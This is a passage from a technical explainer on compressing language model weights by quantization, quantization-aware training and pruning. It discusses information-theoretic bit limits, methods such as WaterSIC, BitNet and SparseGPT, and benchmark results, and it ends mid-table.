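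$$D = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(\lambda_i,\tau), \qquad R = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12\log_2\max\left(1,\frac{\lambda_i}{\tau}\right)$$

When the level is below every λᵢ, the saving over an equal split is ½ log₂ of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the λᵢ to their geometric mean. In the example, these means are 8.5 and 4, so the saving is 0.54 bits per weight.

Real networks contain directions in which the inputs barely vary. In one early attention layer of Llama-3.2-1B, Lifar and colleagues found twelve inputs, out of 2,048, whose standard deviation was below a thousandth of the average. The weights that multiply those inputs can take any value with little effect on the output.

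In practice, the decoder needs the directions, and describing them takes a rotation matrix about as large as the weight matrix itself, which would cancel the savings. But Ordentlich and Polyanskiy point out that a decoder with no information about the inputs loses at most 0.11 bits per weight, provided that the encoder has that information and picks the best entry from a large random codebook. Finding that entry is hard, and even on a plain grid the exact search is computationally infeasible for large layers. They conclude that there is more to gain from better rounding procedures than from better codebooks.

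### WaterSIC

WaterSIC is a method by Lifar and colleagues that approximates waterfilling without sending any rotation. It modifies GPTQ's column-by-column rounding:

1. Sample text supplies the same input statistics that GPTQ uses.
2. For each column, the program calculates how much of its input is unpredictable from the inputs of the columns still to come. Later columns can cancel the effect of a rounding error on the predictable part, but the rest is permanent.
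3. It makes the column's grid step inversely proportional to the size of the unpredictable part, rounds the column and passes the correctable error on.
4. An entropy code compresses the resulting whole numbers. Columns with coarse steps consist mostly of zeros and take few bits.

GPTQ uses the same step for every column, while in WaterSIC the columns can differ a lot. In one attention matrix of Llama-3.2-1B, rounded to about 2 bits per weight on average, the column with the highest entropy had 4.5 bits. The rates are calculated entropies, but Zstandard, an ordinary compression program, came close to them, with 2.0 to 2.14 bits per weight on the matrices tested.

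Lifar and colleagues proved that WaterSIC needs at most 0.255 bits per weight more than the waterfilling limit, whatever the inputs. This gap, ½ log₂(2πe/12), arises because a grid divides space into boxes, while the ideal cells would be nearly spherical. GPTQ's gap can be arbitrarily large, but in practice GPTQ may also be close to optimal. Using input statistics from Llama-3-8B, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy calculated that GPTQ with a random rotation comes within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC at high rates.

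The theorem applies in the limit of small error, so it guarantees nothing at 1 or 2 bits. It measures error on the output of a single layer, and it assumes that the weights are independent Gaussian draws. Lifar and colleagues found that five of the seven kinds of matrix in Llama-2-7B fit a Gaussian to within 1 percent, while the other two have slightly heavier tails. This doesn't establish independence, because training could create patterns across the matrix that wouldn't show up in a histogram of the weights. Such patterns would only lower the number of bits needed, because independent Gaussian weights are the hardest to compress of all weights with the same variance.

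### The measured curves

After rounding, Lifar and colleagues fine-tuned the models by adjusting one scale factor for each row and column, with the rounded codes fixed. They trained these factors on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested the models on separate articles from the same collection and on C4, a collection of web pages. The tests measured perplexity, which depends on the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

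$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\text{average of } \ln p\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Bits per weight | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 9.76 | 12.77 |
| 4 | 9.91 | 13.34 |
| 3 | 10.45 | 15.06 |
| 2 | 13.59 | 27.80 |
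| 1 | 30.47 | 160.70 |

(Another table in *WaterSIC* gives 32.85 for WikiText-2 at 1 bit.) The loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rises without an abrupt jump as bits are removed. It exceeds the original model's by 0.015 at 4 bits, 0.068 at 3, 0.33 at 2 and 1.14 at 1. Each bit removed therefore multiplies the excess loss by between three and five, close to the factor of four in the Gaussian formula. This is some evidence that the simple theory describes real networks, even at rates where the guarantee doesn't hold.

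For the larger Qwen3-8B, *WaterSIC* also includes scores on MMLU and WinoGrande. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to. Guessing would score about 25 percent on MMLU and 50 percent on WinoGrande.

| Bits per weight | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
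| 16 (original) | 9.73 | 13.30 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
| 4.125 | 9.67 | 13.49 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| 3.125 | 9.73 | 13.83 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| 2.125 | 10.18 | 16.54 | 61.7 | 68.9 |

At 4.125 bits, the compressed model has a lower WikiText-2 perplexity than the original because fine-tuning adapted it to Wikipedia articles. Before fine-tuning, its perplexity was 9.79, slightly higher than the original's. Fine-tuning didn't help on C4, where the compressed model still does worse than the original.

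Two models with equal perplexity can still make different predictions. Suppose one model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, and another gives both a probability of 0.25. Each has a perplexity of 4 on these tokens. The 3.125-bit Qwen3-8B has exactly the same WikiText-2 perplexity as the original, but scores 2.6 points lower on MMLU.

### Which error to measure

The number of bits per weight that Qwen3-8B needs varies by a factor of five, depending on the error allowed. About 2 bits are enough to preserve its WinoGrande score, and about 3 to preserve its WikiText-2 perplexity. Staying within one point of its original MMLU score takes about 4. At 4.125 bits, C4 perplexity is still 1.4 percent above the original model's, and restoring every weight exactly takes between 10 and 11 bits.

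Error measures closer to the weights also give different numbers of bits. In the Gaussian model, keeping the squared weight error to 1 percent takes 3.32 bits per weight. In the two-direction example, keeping the squared output error to 1 percent takes only 2.78 bits per weight, because the weaker direction can be stored less precisely.

Engineers mostly minimize layer-output error because it is cheap to compute, but what they usually want is for the whole model to make the same predictions. The standard measure of that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities *p* for the next token and the compressed model's probabilities *q*:

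$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. *OptRot* (2025) sets out the approximations that lead from KL divergence to layer error. For small changes, the divergence is roughly a quadratic function of the weight errors. The next approximation treats the layers as independent and splits each layer's part of that function into two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the sensitivity of the final predictions to its outputs. Replacing the second matrix with the identity gives the ordinary layer error, which treats every output of a layer as equally important to the final predictions.

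The approximation can be poor. On a small Llama model with 4-bit weights and activations (the numbers passed between layers), *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) found only a weak correlation between layer-output error and KL divergence, which became stronger when the sensitivity term was restored. *QUASAR* (2026) found that error weighted by its effect on the loss, measured before retraining, predicted the KL divergence after retraining almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Plain layer error is still useful for coarse comparisons, since *Any-Rate* (2026) reports that it ranks settings in the same order as perplexity does when the settings' errors differ substantially.

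Waterfilling also works when error is measured on the whole model's final output. In *Radio*, Young (2025) assigned bits to each group of weights according to how sensitive that output is to changes in the group. Doubling the sensitivity adds one bit per weight, and groups with too little sensitivity get no bits.

Each of these measures also depends on the text used to compute it. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves, with a two-input layer, that choosing codes with a smaller error on the calibration data can increase the error on a new input. The effect is large in practice. Lifar and colleagues rounded Llama-3.2-1B to 2 bits without fine-tuning. When calibrated on WikiText-2, the model had a perplexity of 16.2 on WikiText-2 and 37.7 on C4. When calibrated on RedPajama, a broader mixture, it had a perplexity of 27.4 on WikiText-2 and 30.3 on C4. Directions rarely used for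 one kind of text may be important for another, so a bit count is always relative to some set of inputs.

Task accuracy is closest to what users care about, but it can hide changes. A model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same score as before. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found such changes in rounded models before their accuracy fell much. KL divergence is better at detecting these changes. According to *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), it consistently predicts how many answers differ from the original model's, but only sometimes predicts whether they are better or worse.

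Very small KL divergences seem not to reduce accuracy. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to six models and found that all six kept their original accuracy while the divergence was below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell roughly linearly, and mathematics and code were more sensitive than finding a fact in a long text.

### Limits for a layer and for a whole network

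The waterfilling limit is the fewest bits needed to copy one weight matrix so that its outputs stay nearly the same. A network doesn't need such a copy if very different weights would make the same predictions. In the network with duplicated neurons described earlier, waterfilling accounts for some of the redundancy in the layer after the duplicates, because the difference between twin inputs is always zero and that direction gets no bits. But the incoming weights of each pair are also identical, and the formula counts them as two independent sets, so the limit is well above the number of bits the function requires.

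Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, tested how much space this freedom can save. He searched for alternative weights that an ordinary compression program could store in fewer bytes. Some rewrites, such as reordering neurons and rescaling them by powers of two, leave the function exactly the same. In SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, these saved 14,416 bytes out of about 208 million, or less than 0.01 percent. Allowing small changes in the model's predictions saved up to 43 million bytes, or 21 percent. In the 360-million-parameter version, the saving reached 23.4 percent, at a KL divergence of 0.009.

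Rotations save more storage than his exact rewrites. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) reports that the method in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* saves up to 5 to 7 percent. Rounding still saves far more, so exact symmetries don't seriously undermine the layerwise calculation.

Approximate alternatives are a bigger problem for Koike-Akino's experiment, which can't rule out much shorter descriptions using weights that look nothing like the original. Its search stayed close to the original weights, since it only shortened mantissas and set small weights to zero. Even the smallest version of the larger model takes about 9.5 bits per weight, far more than with ordinary 4-bit rounding.

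The WaterSIC results suggest that the error can be reduced further without adding bits. At 2 bits, fine-tuning the scale factors lowered the WikiText-2 perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 16.19 to 13.59. PV-Tuning, which also changes the codes during recovery training, does better on some tests. For Llama-3-8B at 2 bits, it reached a C4 perplexity of 8.29, compared with 9.60 for the best version of WaterSIC and 7.10 for the original model. Part of PV-Tuning's advantage may come from the calibration text, because WaterSIC used only WikiText-2.

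The layerwise formula estimates how many bits it takes to preserve particular weight matrices. A model with the same abilities but different weights could need fewer bits, so the formula does not give a lower limit for a network's function.

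## Models trained with few-bit weights

Quantization-aware training is one way to find weights that do the same job in fewer bits. It rounds the weights during training, which takes far more computation than rounding a finished model but lets them settle at values that still work after rounding.

### Training through the rounding

The computer keeps two versions of every weight, an ordinary high-precision number and its rounded value. One training step goes as follows:

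1. Round each high-precision weight to the nearest point on the grid.
2. Run the network with the rounded weights and measure the error in its predictions.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the change in the error for a small change in each rounded weight.
4. Use that gradient to shift the high-precision weights.

After the last step, engineers keep the rounded weights and delete the high-precision ones.

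The weights −0.30, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.60 from before can also be rounded to a grid of only three values, −*s*, 0 and *s*. With *s* set to their average absolute value, 0.28, the rounded weights are −0.28, 0, 0 and 0.28. If the gradient then raises the high-precision copy of the third weight by 0.01 at every step, the rounded value stays at 0 for two steps and jumps to *s* on the third, when the copy reaches 0.15 and is closer to *s* than to 0. Without the copy, rounding would return the weight from 0.01 to 0 at every step, so it would never change.

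Step 4 needs a shortcut. Rounding is a staircase function, flat almost everywhere, so a tiny change in a high-precision weight usually has no effect on the error and the true gradient is zero. The usual solution, as Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, is the straight-through estimator. It uses the gradient for the rounded weight *ŵ* as if it were the gradient for the high-precision weight *w*:

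$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \begin{cases} \partial L/\partial \hat w & \text{if } w \text{ lies within the range of the grid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *L* is the loss. The approximation is crude, and weights near the midpoint between two grid values can flip back and forth instead of settling. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rotates the weights before rounding, then ignores the gradient wherever the rounding error is large, because the estimate is least reliable there.

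### BitNet and ternary weights

BitNet (2023) introduced a method for training large language models from random starting values with 1-bit weights, each either +1 or −1. Its successor, BitNet b1.58, added zero as a third value. A weight with three equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, hence the name. Five such weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, so they fit in one byte, at 1.6 bits each. Many programs use 2 bits per weight instead because that format is faster to unpack.

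*pQuant* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) reports that the original BitNet reached about 90 percent of the accuracy of a 16-bit model. It reports 61 and 69 percent for two methods that round finished models to a similar precision, and up to 79 percent for methods that train a finished model further. These figures come from different experiments, but the differences are large enough to suggest that low-bit training finds weights that rounding alone doesn't.

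Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a layer's output changes when one weight is set to zero and the others are adjusted to compensate. In a 16-bit Llama model, a small share of the weights matter far more than the rest, while in a 1-bit BitNet of similar size, the weights matter almost equally. They think this evenness holds 1-bit models back, so they added a small branch of 8-bit weights, which make up 4 to 5 percent of the total and raise the average to about 1.3 bits per weight. Their 700-million-parameter model matched a 1.3-billion-parameter BitNet trained on the same amount of text, with roughly 30 percent fewer bits.

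In *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026), training sets the precision of each group of weights, at an average of about 1.8 bits. The precisions settle within the first fifth of training. A fixed recipe, with 4 bits in the first block of layers and 2 bits in the others, then does equally well, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on setting the precision group by group.

### Effective parameters

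A 1-bit weight is less useful than a 16-bit one, but a file of fixed size has room for many more of them. To compare the two, researchers fit an effective parameter count, the number of full-precision parameters that would give the same loss. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, used this formula:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N f(P), \qquad f(P) = 1 - e^{-P/\gamma}$$

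*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *P* the bits per weight. The function *f* gives the fraction of a full-precision parameter that one low-precision weight is worth. The other symbols are fitted constants, including *E*, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Maskey and colleagues trained models with 0.8, 1.4 and 3.9 billion parameters on 8 to 50 billion tokens, at six precisions from 1.25 to about 8.25 bits. Each run used BF16 for the first 1,000 steps and rounded weights after that. They compared evenly spaced grids of allowed values with grids chosen by k-means, a clustering procedure that places the values where weights are common. Each group of 64 weights shared a 16-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so their "1-bit" format takes 1.25 bits. The formula fitted the measured losses well (R² of about 0.96), with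 γ = 3.32 for the k-means grids.

At 1.25 bits, *f* is 1 − e^(−1.25/3.32), or about 0.31. It takes 1 / 0.31, or about 3.2, such weights to equal one full-precision parameter, and they occupy about 4 bits. The same calculation at other precisions gives:

| Bits per weight | Effective parameters per weight | Bits per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 4.0 |
| 2.25 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 4.25 | 0.72 | 5.9 |
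| 8.25 | 0.92 | 9.0 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 16.1 |

The last column is calculated from the fit. Maskey and colleagues plot the inverse of these values but don't report the values themselves. As *P* approaches zero, *f(P)* approaches *P*/3.32, so the value in the last column approaches 3.3 bits. That limit is an extrapolation, since they trained no models below 1.25 bits.

The formula also partly determines the conclusion. *P*/*f(P)* rises with *P* for any positive γ, so whatever the data, the fewest bits will come out best in the fit and an intermediate precision never can. A figure of 4 bits per parameter means that 4 bits of 1.25-bit weights lower the loss as much as one full-precision parameter does, not that a parameter contains 4 bits of information.

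### Three models of the same size on disk

Maskey and colleagues then tested the prediction on larger models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in BF16, a 12-billion-parameter one with 4-bit weights and a 31-billion-parameter one with 1-bit weights. Each takes up about 7.7 or 7.8 gigabytes. They trained each model on about 150 billion tokens, then briefly on instructions. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

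| Test | 4B, 16-bit | 12B, 4-bit | 31B, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 50.2 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.2 | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval Instruct (Python functions) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |

Both low-precision models beat the BF16 model on all twelve tests, usually by a wide margin. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine of the twelve, but several of the differences are small. These results agree with the formula, which gives about 3.9 billion effective parameters for the BF16 model, 8.3 billion for the 4-bit model and 9.6 billion for the 1-bit model. Most of the gain comes from going from 16 bits to 4.

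The models in this comparison use the same amount of memory and training data but different amounts of computation. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so training the 31-billion-parameter model took about eight times as much computation as training the BF16 model. The BF16 model would also have improved with eight times as much text. The ranking of the two low-precision models also depends on the test. The 4-bit model consistently matched or beat the 1-bit model on multiple-choice tests during the main training run, while the 1-bit model's clearest advantage is in writing code after instruction training.

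### The best precision for a given amount of memory

Other studies of the same trade-off have reached different conclusions. ParetoQ, a 2025 comparison of precisions from 1 to 4 bits by Liu and colleagues, favoured 2 bits or slightly fewer, while Panferov and colleagues favoured about 4 bits.

Much of the gap between 4 bits and 1 comes from differences in what the researchers rounded. In their main experiments, Panferov and colleagues rounded the activations as well as the weights. They trained Llama-style models with 30 to 800 million parameters and fitted a separate multiplier for each precision, so they could find an optimum at an intermediate precision. The last column shows the bits divided by the multiplier.

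| Bits for weights and activations | Effective parameters per weight | Bits per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

At 4 bits, the figure is close to the 5.9 bits from the other fit. At 1 bit, it is more than ten times higher because 1-bit activations restrict what the layers can pass to each other. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, 2 bits gave the best results and 1 bit was about as good as 3. This experiment is more relevant to how much the weights need to store, and its results agree with ParetoQ's.

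The best precision also depends on the grid. For an 8-gigabyte model whose embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers, and here also the output layer) stay in BF16, Maskey and colleagues calculated that the best precision was 1 bit with k-means grids and 2 bits with evenly spaced grids. It can be higher for much smaller models, because the embeddings take up more of the file and shrinking the other weights saves a smaller share of it.

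Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, fitted a formula to 757 runs and found that, for a fixed file size, the best precision falls as the training budget grows. Using fewer bits per weight fits more parameters in the same file, so each training token takes more computation, and a small budget trains a large 1-bit model on too little text. Studies that don't account for this extra computation favour low precision. Panferov and colleagues trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 400-million-parameter 4-bit model took about 16 times as much computation as the 100-million-parameter 16-bit model with the same file size.

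The trend can reverse when computation, rather than memory, is limited. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) predicts that the best precision rises with the computing budget when training does its arithmetic, including the gradients, at low precision. The best precision also depends on the task. For reasoning models, *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) found that 4 bits generally made the best use of memory on knowledge tests, while mathematics needed 8 bits or more.

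These studies agree more that 16-bit weights are rarely the best use of memory. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that BF16 models in the Apertus family of language models were almost never the best choice for the memory they used, though mathematics was a partial exception.

### How much of the training to do at low precision

Training with rounded weights from the beginning isn't usually the best approach, because the straight-through estimator makes the gradients less accurate. Most developers train at high precision first and switch later. ParetoQ recommended using about 10 percent of training for the low-precision phase. Dremov and colleagues found that the best share grows with the length of training. They trained models with 86 million to 2.2 billion parameters, the smallest on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and their fit for the best share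 simplifies to

$$\text{share} = e^{-6.73/\ln S}, \qquad S = \frac{D}{N \times B/8}$$

where *B* is the number of bits per weight, so *S* is the number of training tokens per byte of weights. For a one-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, 100 billion tokens give *S* = 200 and a best share of 28 percent. A trillion tokens give 41 percent. With 1-bit weights, the shares are 37 and 47 percent. The formula's predictions are off by about 9 percentage points on average.

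Choosing the wrong share of training to do at low precision wastes the most tokens at 1 bit. In the most extreme case, the best share needed about half as many tokens as a fixed 10 percent to reach the same loss. At 4 bits, Dremov and colleagues saved up to another 14 percent of the tokens by switching to low precision before the learning rate began to fall. They suspect that rounding otherwise destroys many of the small adjustments made at the end of high-precision training. Some of the harm that low precision appeared to do in older studies may therefore have come from a poor training schedule.

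### Facts in ternary models

The effective parameter count depends on loss, but models with similar losses can store different amounts of information. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters on invented biographies. They knew how many bits of information the biographies contained, so they could calculate how many the models had learned. With a standard training schedule, the smallest ternary model stored 36 percent as much as a 16-bit model of the same size, and the largest stored only 6 percent as much. Except at the largest size, the ternary models' perplexity was only 1.4 to 1.6 times that of the 16-bit models.

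The number of biographies per parameter was the same at every size, so a limit on what ternary weights can hold wouldn't explain this pattern. The larger models learned the facts, and then their scores collapsed as the learning rate fell through a certain range. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse in the 25-million-parameter models to the month of birth, which none of the ternary models could predict. The output weights for the month kept growing, so the models came to assign high probability to wrong months, while their other predictions stayed the same. The capacity formula subtracts these errors from the total, so a score of 6 percent doesn't mean the models lost 94 percent of the facts.

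A schedule with a short final reduction in the learning rate brought the two largest ternary models up to about a quarter of the 16-bit score. This remaining loss is large enough to be a reason to doubt claims, based on perplexity alone, that ternary training is nearly lossless. But the models are tiny, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar deliberately gave them more facts than they could store. With a third as many biographies, the 25-million-parameter ternary model reached 49 percent of the 16-bit score, and with about a sixth as many, the 50-million-parameter model reached 78 percent.

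### What the bits per weight leave out

As with rounded models, a label such as "1-bit" usually excludes the embeddings. In the 31-billion-parameter model, the embeddings and output layer have 5 percent of the parameters but take up 41 percent of the file, because they stay in BF16. Including them raises the average from 1.25 to 2.0 bits per weight, and from 4 to about 6.4 bits per effective parameter. This extra storage may be avoidable, since the fixed recipe in *Variable Bit-width Quantization* stores the output layer at an average of 1.18 bits per weight, with different precisions for common and rare words.

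Training also needs much more memory than the size of the finished file. The high-precision copies take up as much space as in ordinary training, and the optimizer, the program that updates them, stores further numbers for each weight. *ResQAdam* (2026) describes an optimizer that needs about 75 percent less memory for those numbers but still updates high-precision weights. *Beyond Shadow Weights* (2026) describes a method that trains without the copies and uses 10 to 26 percent less memory at its peak. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this method also beat ordinary quantization-aware training at 2 bits, so the copies may not be necessary for training. The finished network runs without them, so they don't count towards the information it needs.

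## Pruning and sparse subnetworks

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, so a file needs to store only the surviving weights and a mask, which records their positions. Engineers have removed about 90 percent of the weights of some image classifiers without losing accuracy. The mask also holds information, and training may have needed the extra weights, so this result does not show that 90 percent of the weights held no information.

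### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, regardless of the inputs they multiply. A weight of 0.5 on an input of about 0.1 adds about 0.05 to a neuron's sum, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of about 2 adds about 0.2. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight before the first, although the second adds more to the sum.

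Two older methods estimate how much the loss would rise. At the end of training the loss is close to a minimum, where its slope is near zero, so a small change *δ* in the weights raises it by about ½*δ*ᵀ*Cδ*. Here *C* is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1989, uses only the diagonal of *C*. Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1993, uses the whole matrix and adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for each removal. Their estimates of the cost of removing weight *i* are

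$$\text{Damage: } \tfrac12\, C_{ii}\, w_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Surgeon: } \frac{w_i^2}{2\,[C^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

The rounding example had two weights, 0.11 and 0.12, whose inputs were always equal. Removing the first doesn't change the output if the second rises to 0.23, and only Optimal Brain Surgeon accounts for this.

For a large language model, *C* would be too large to use, so newer methods replace the loss with the error in each layer's output, as GPTQ does. The diagonal estimate then becomes the squared weight times the average squared input. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which ranks weights by the square root of this estimate, the size of the weight times the typical size of its input. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, and it leaves the weights it keeps unchanged. *SparseGPT* (2023) introduced a method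 that adjusts the remaining weights after pruning.

All these rules leave zeros scattered across a matrix, which most chips can't use to save time. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, layers or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that gather information from other words), leaving a smaller ordinary network. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that keeps two of every four neighbouring weights, and recent Nvidia chips can process it faster. *Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) points out that every structured pattern is a special case of scattered zeros, so the best scattered pattern is always at least as accurate as the best structured one.

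### The cost of the mask

If a share *s* of the weights is zero and the zeros follow no pattern, the mask takes *H(s)* bits per position. With *b* bits for each surviving weight, the total is

$$\text{bits per original weight} = (1-s)\,b + H(s), \qquad H(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

| Sparsity | Mask, bits per position | Total with 16-bit survivors | Total with 4-bit survivors | Mask bits per survivor |
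|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 4.81 | 1.81 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.07 | 0.87 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 8.1 |

At 90 percent sparsity and 4 bits per remaining weight, the mask that records which weights remain takes up more than half of the file. Removing 90 percent of the weights from a 4-bit model therefore removes only 78 percent of its bits. Structured masks take almost no space because they need only one bit per neuron. A 2:4 mask keeps two of every four weights, so each group has six possible patterns, which is 0.65 bits per weight. Nvidia's format uses a full bit per weight because it stores a 2-bit index for each remaining weight.

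The formula is the entropy of a list of weights in which zero is one of the allowed values. For the earlier ternary example, in which half the weights were 0, it gives 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5 bits, the same as before. A ternary model therefore already contains a mask. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) describes a way to train ternary weights that also follow a pattern like 2:4. Ordinary rounding creates zeros too. Kuzmin and colleagues found that 35 percent of the weights were zero in 4-bit versions of a standard collection of pretrained models.

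### From image classifiers to language models

*Deep Compression* (2015) reports that pruning cut AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 60 million weights to 6.7 million. Pruning and rounding together shrank the network to 3 percent of its original size with no loss of accuracy. The original used 32 bits per weight, so this is about 1 bit per original weight. With either technique alone, accuracy began to fall when the network was compressed below about 8 percent of its original size.

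Language models can be pruned less heavily. SparseGPT could remove 60 percent of the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, more than 100 billion from each, with little increase in perplexity and no retraining. In smaller models, perplexity rises at lower levels of pruning. *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports that removing 40 percent of the weights of LLaMA-7B raised its WikiText-2 perplexity from 5.68 to 6.32 with SparseGPT, 6.39 with Wanda and 8.59 with magnitude pruning. *Automatic Pruning Discovery for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing 50 percent by magnitude pruning raised perplexity from about 5 to 14.89 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from about 3 to 4.98 in the 70-billion-parameter version. *D²Prune* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model scored higher on question answering after a better method removed half its weights than it had before.

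Pruning may also damage newer models more than older ones. Wanda's 2:4 pattern roughly doubled the perplexity of Llama-2-7B, to 11.02. It raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B from 5.83 to 21.58, according to *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025). Llama 3 was trained on much more text than Llama 2, but as with rounding, that may not be the cause.

Most pruning methods fail somewhere above 50 to 60 percent sparsity. In *The Unseen Frontier*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to matching each layer's original outputs separately. Small errors compound from layer to layer, and the best sparse network may not need to reproduce those outputs. Their method, ELSA, minimizes the whole model's loss, using two copies of the weights. It trains the first copy on text, with a penalty for differing from the second, and repeatedly resets the second to a nearby sparse version of the first.

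*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a method called ETAPS. It removes weights in 32 stages, each time those with the smallest product of weight magnitude and average gradient magnitude, and trains a small share of the remaining weights between stages. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity and, for ETAPS, also the average score on seven question-answering tasks.

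| Sparsity | Llama-2-7B, SparseGPT | Llama-2-7B, ETAPS | Llama-2-13B, ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.47 / 60.2% | 4.88 / 63.4% |
| 70% | 27.77 | 10.99 / 49.2% | 9.37 / 56.3% |
| 80% | 119.4 | 14.17 / 44.5% | 11.93 / 50.2% |
| 90% | 1,369 | 20.98 / 38.8% | 17.50 / 41.9% |

Quality now declines gradually instead of collapsing, but 90 percent sparsity is still very damaging. Models with perplexities in the thousands score about 32 or 33 percent on these tasks, roughly what guessing achieves. The 7-billion-parameter model kept about 60 percent of its accuracy above that baseline at 70 percent sparsity, and less than a quarter at 90 percent.

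Heavy pruning damages larger models too. At 90 percent sparsity, Llama-2-70B has about 7 billion weights left and a perplexity of 11.69, up from 3.32. The unpruned Llama-2-7B has about as many weights, needs no mask, and has a perplexity of 5.47. ETAPS used only about 67 million training tokens, so longer retraining might narrow this gap.

Task scores alone can mislead at high sparsity. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) compared structured pruning methods on Qwen3-14B. At 90 and 99 percent sparsity, the method with the best average score had infinite perplexity, so its score was due to chance.

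### Pruning and rounding at equal size

Kuzmin and colleagues compared pruning with quantization on nine models, mostly for vision, giving each technique the same amount of further training. They matched 50 percent sparsity with 8-bit weights, 75 percent with 4-bit weights and so on, without counting the mask that records which weights survive. Pruning did better in only two of the 63 comparisons, both on the image classifier ResNet-50. The clearer of the two was at a nominal 2 bits per weight, where pruning scored 74.3 percent and quantization 72.3. At that size, pruning keeps 12.5 percent of the weights at 16 bits each, and the mask raises the true size to 2.54 bits per weight. Even this advantage is doubtful, because quantization to 3 bits scored 75.5 percent.

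Keeping the remaining weights in 16 bits is wasteful, so a fairer test rounds them too. Qin (2026) ran this test in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* and counted the mask's bits. A 2:4 model with its remaining weights in 4 bits takes 3 bits per original weight, or 3.1 with the shared scales, the same as an ordinary 3-bit model. Without retraining, the sparse version of Qwen3-8B had a perplexity 3.75 higher than the 3-bit version and scored 18.4 points lower on the GSM8K maths problems, but it scored 10.5 points higher at finding facts in long texts.

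The main reason is that storing the remaining weights more precisely can't restore the removed ones. For Gaussian weights, the 2:4 pattern loses 13.2 percent of the sum of squares. Choosing the same number of zeros freely lowers this loss to about 7.1 percent. An ideal 3-bit code would have an error of 1.6 percent.

When a network is trained with some weights fixed at zero, the other weights can adapt. In *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025), Frantar, Evci and colleagues trained Llama-style models with sparse or low-precision weights from the start and fitted effective parameter counts. The last two columns are calculated from their results and include the mask but not the shared scales.

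| Format | Effective parameters per weight | Bits per weight | Bits per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
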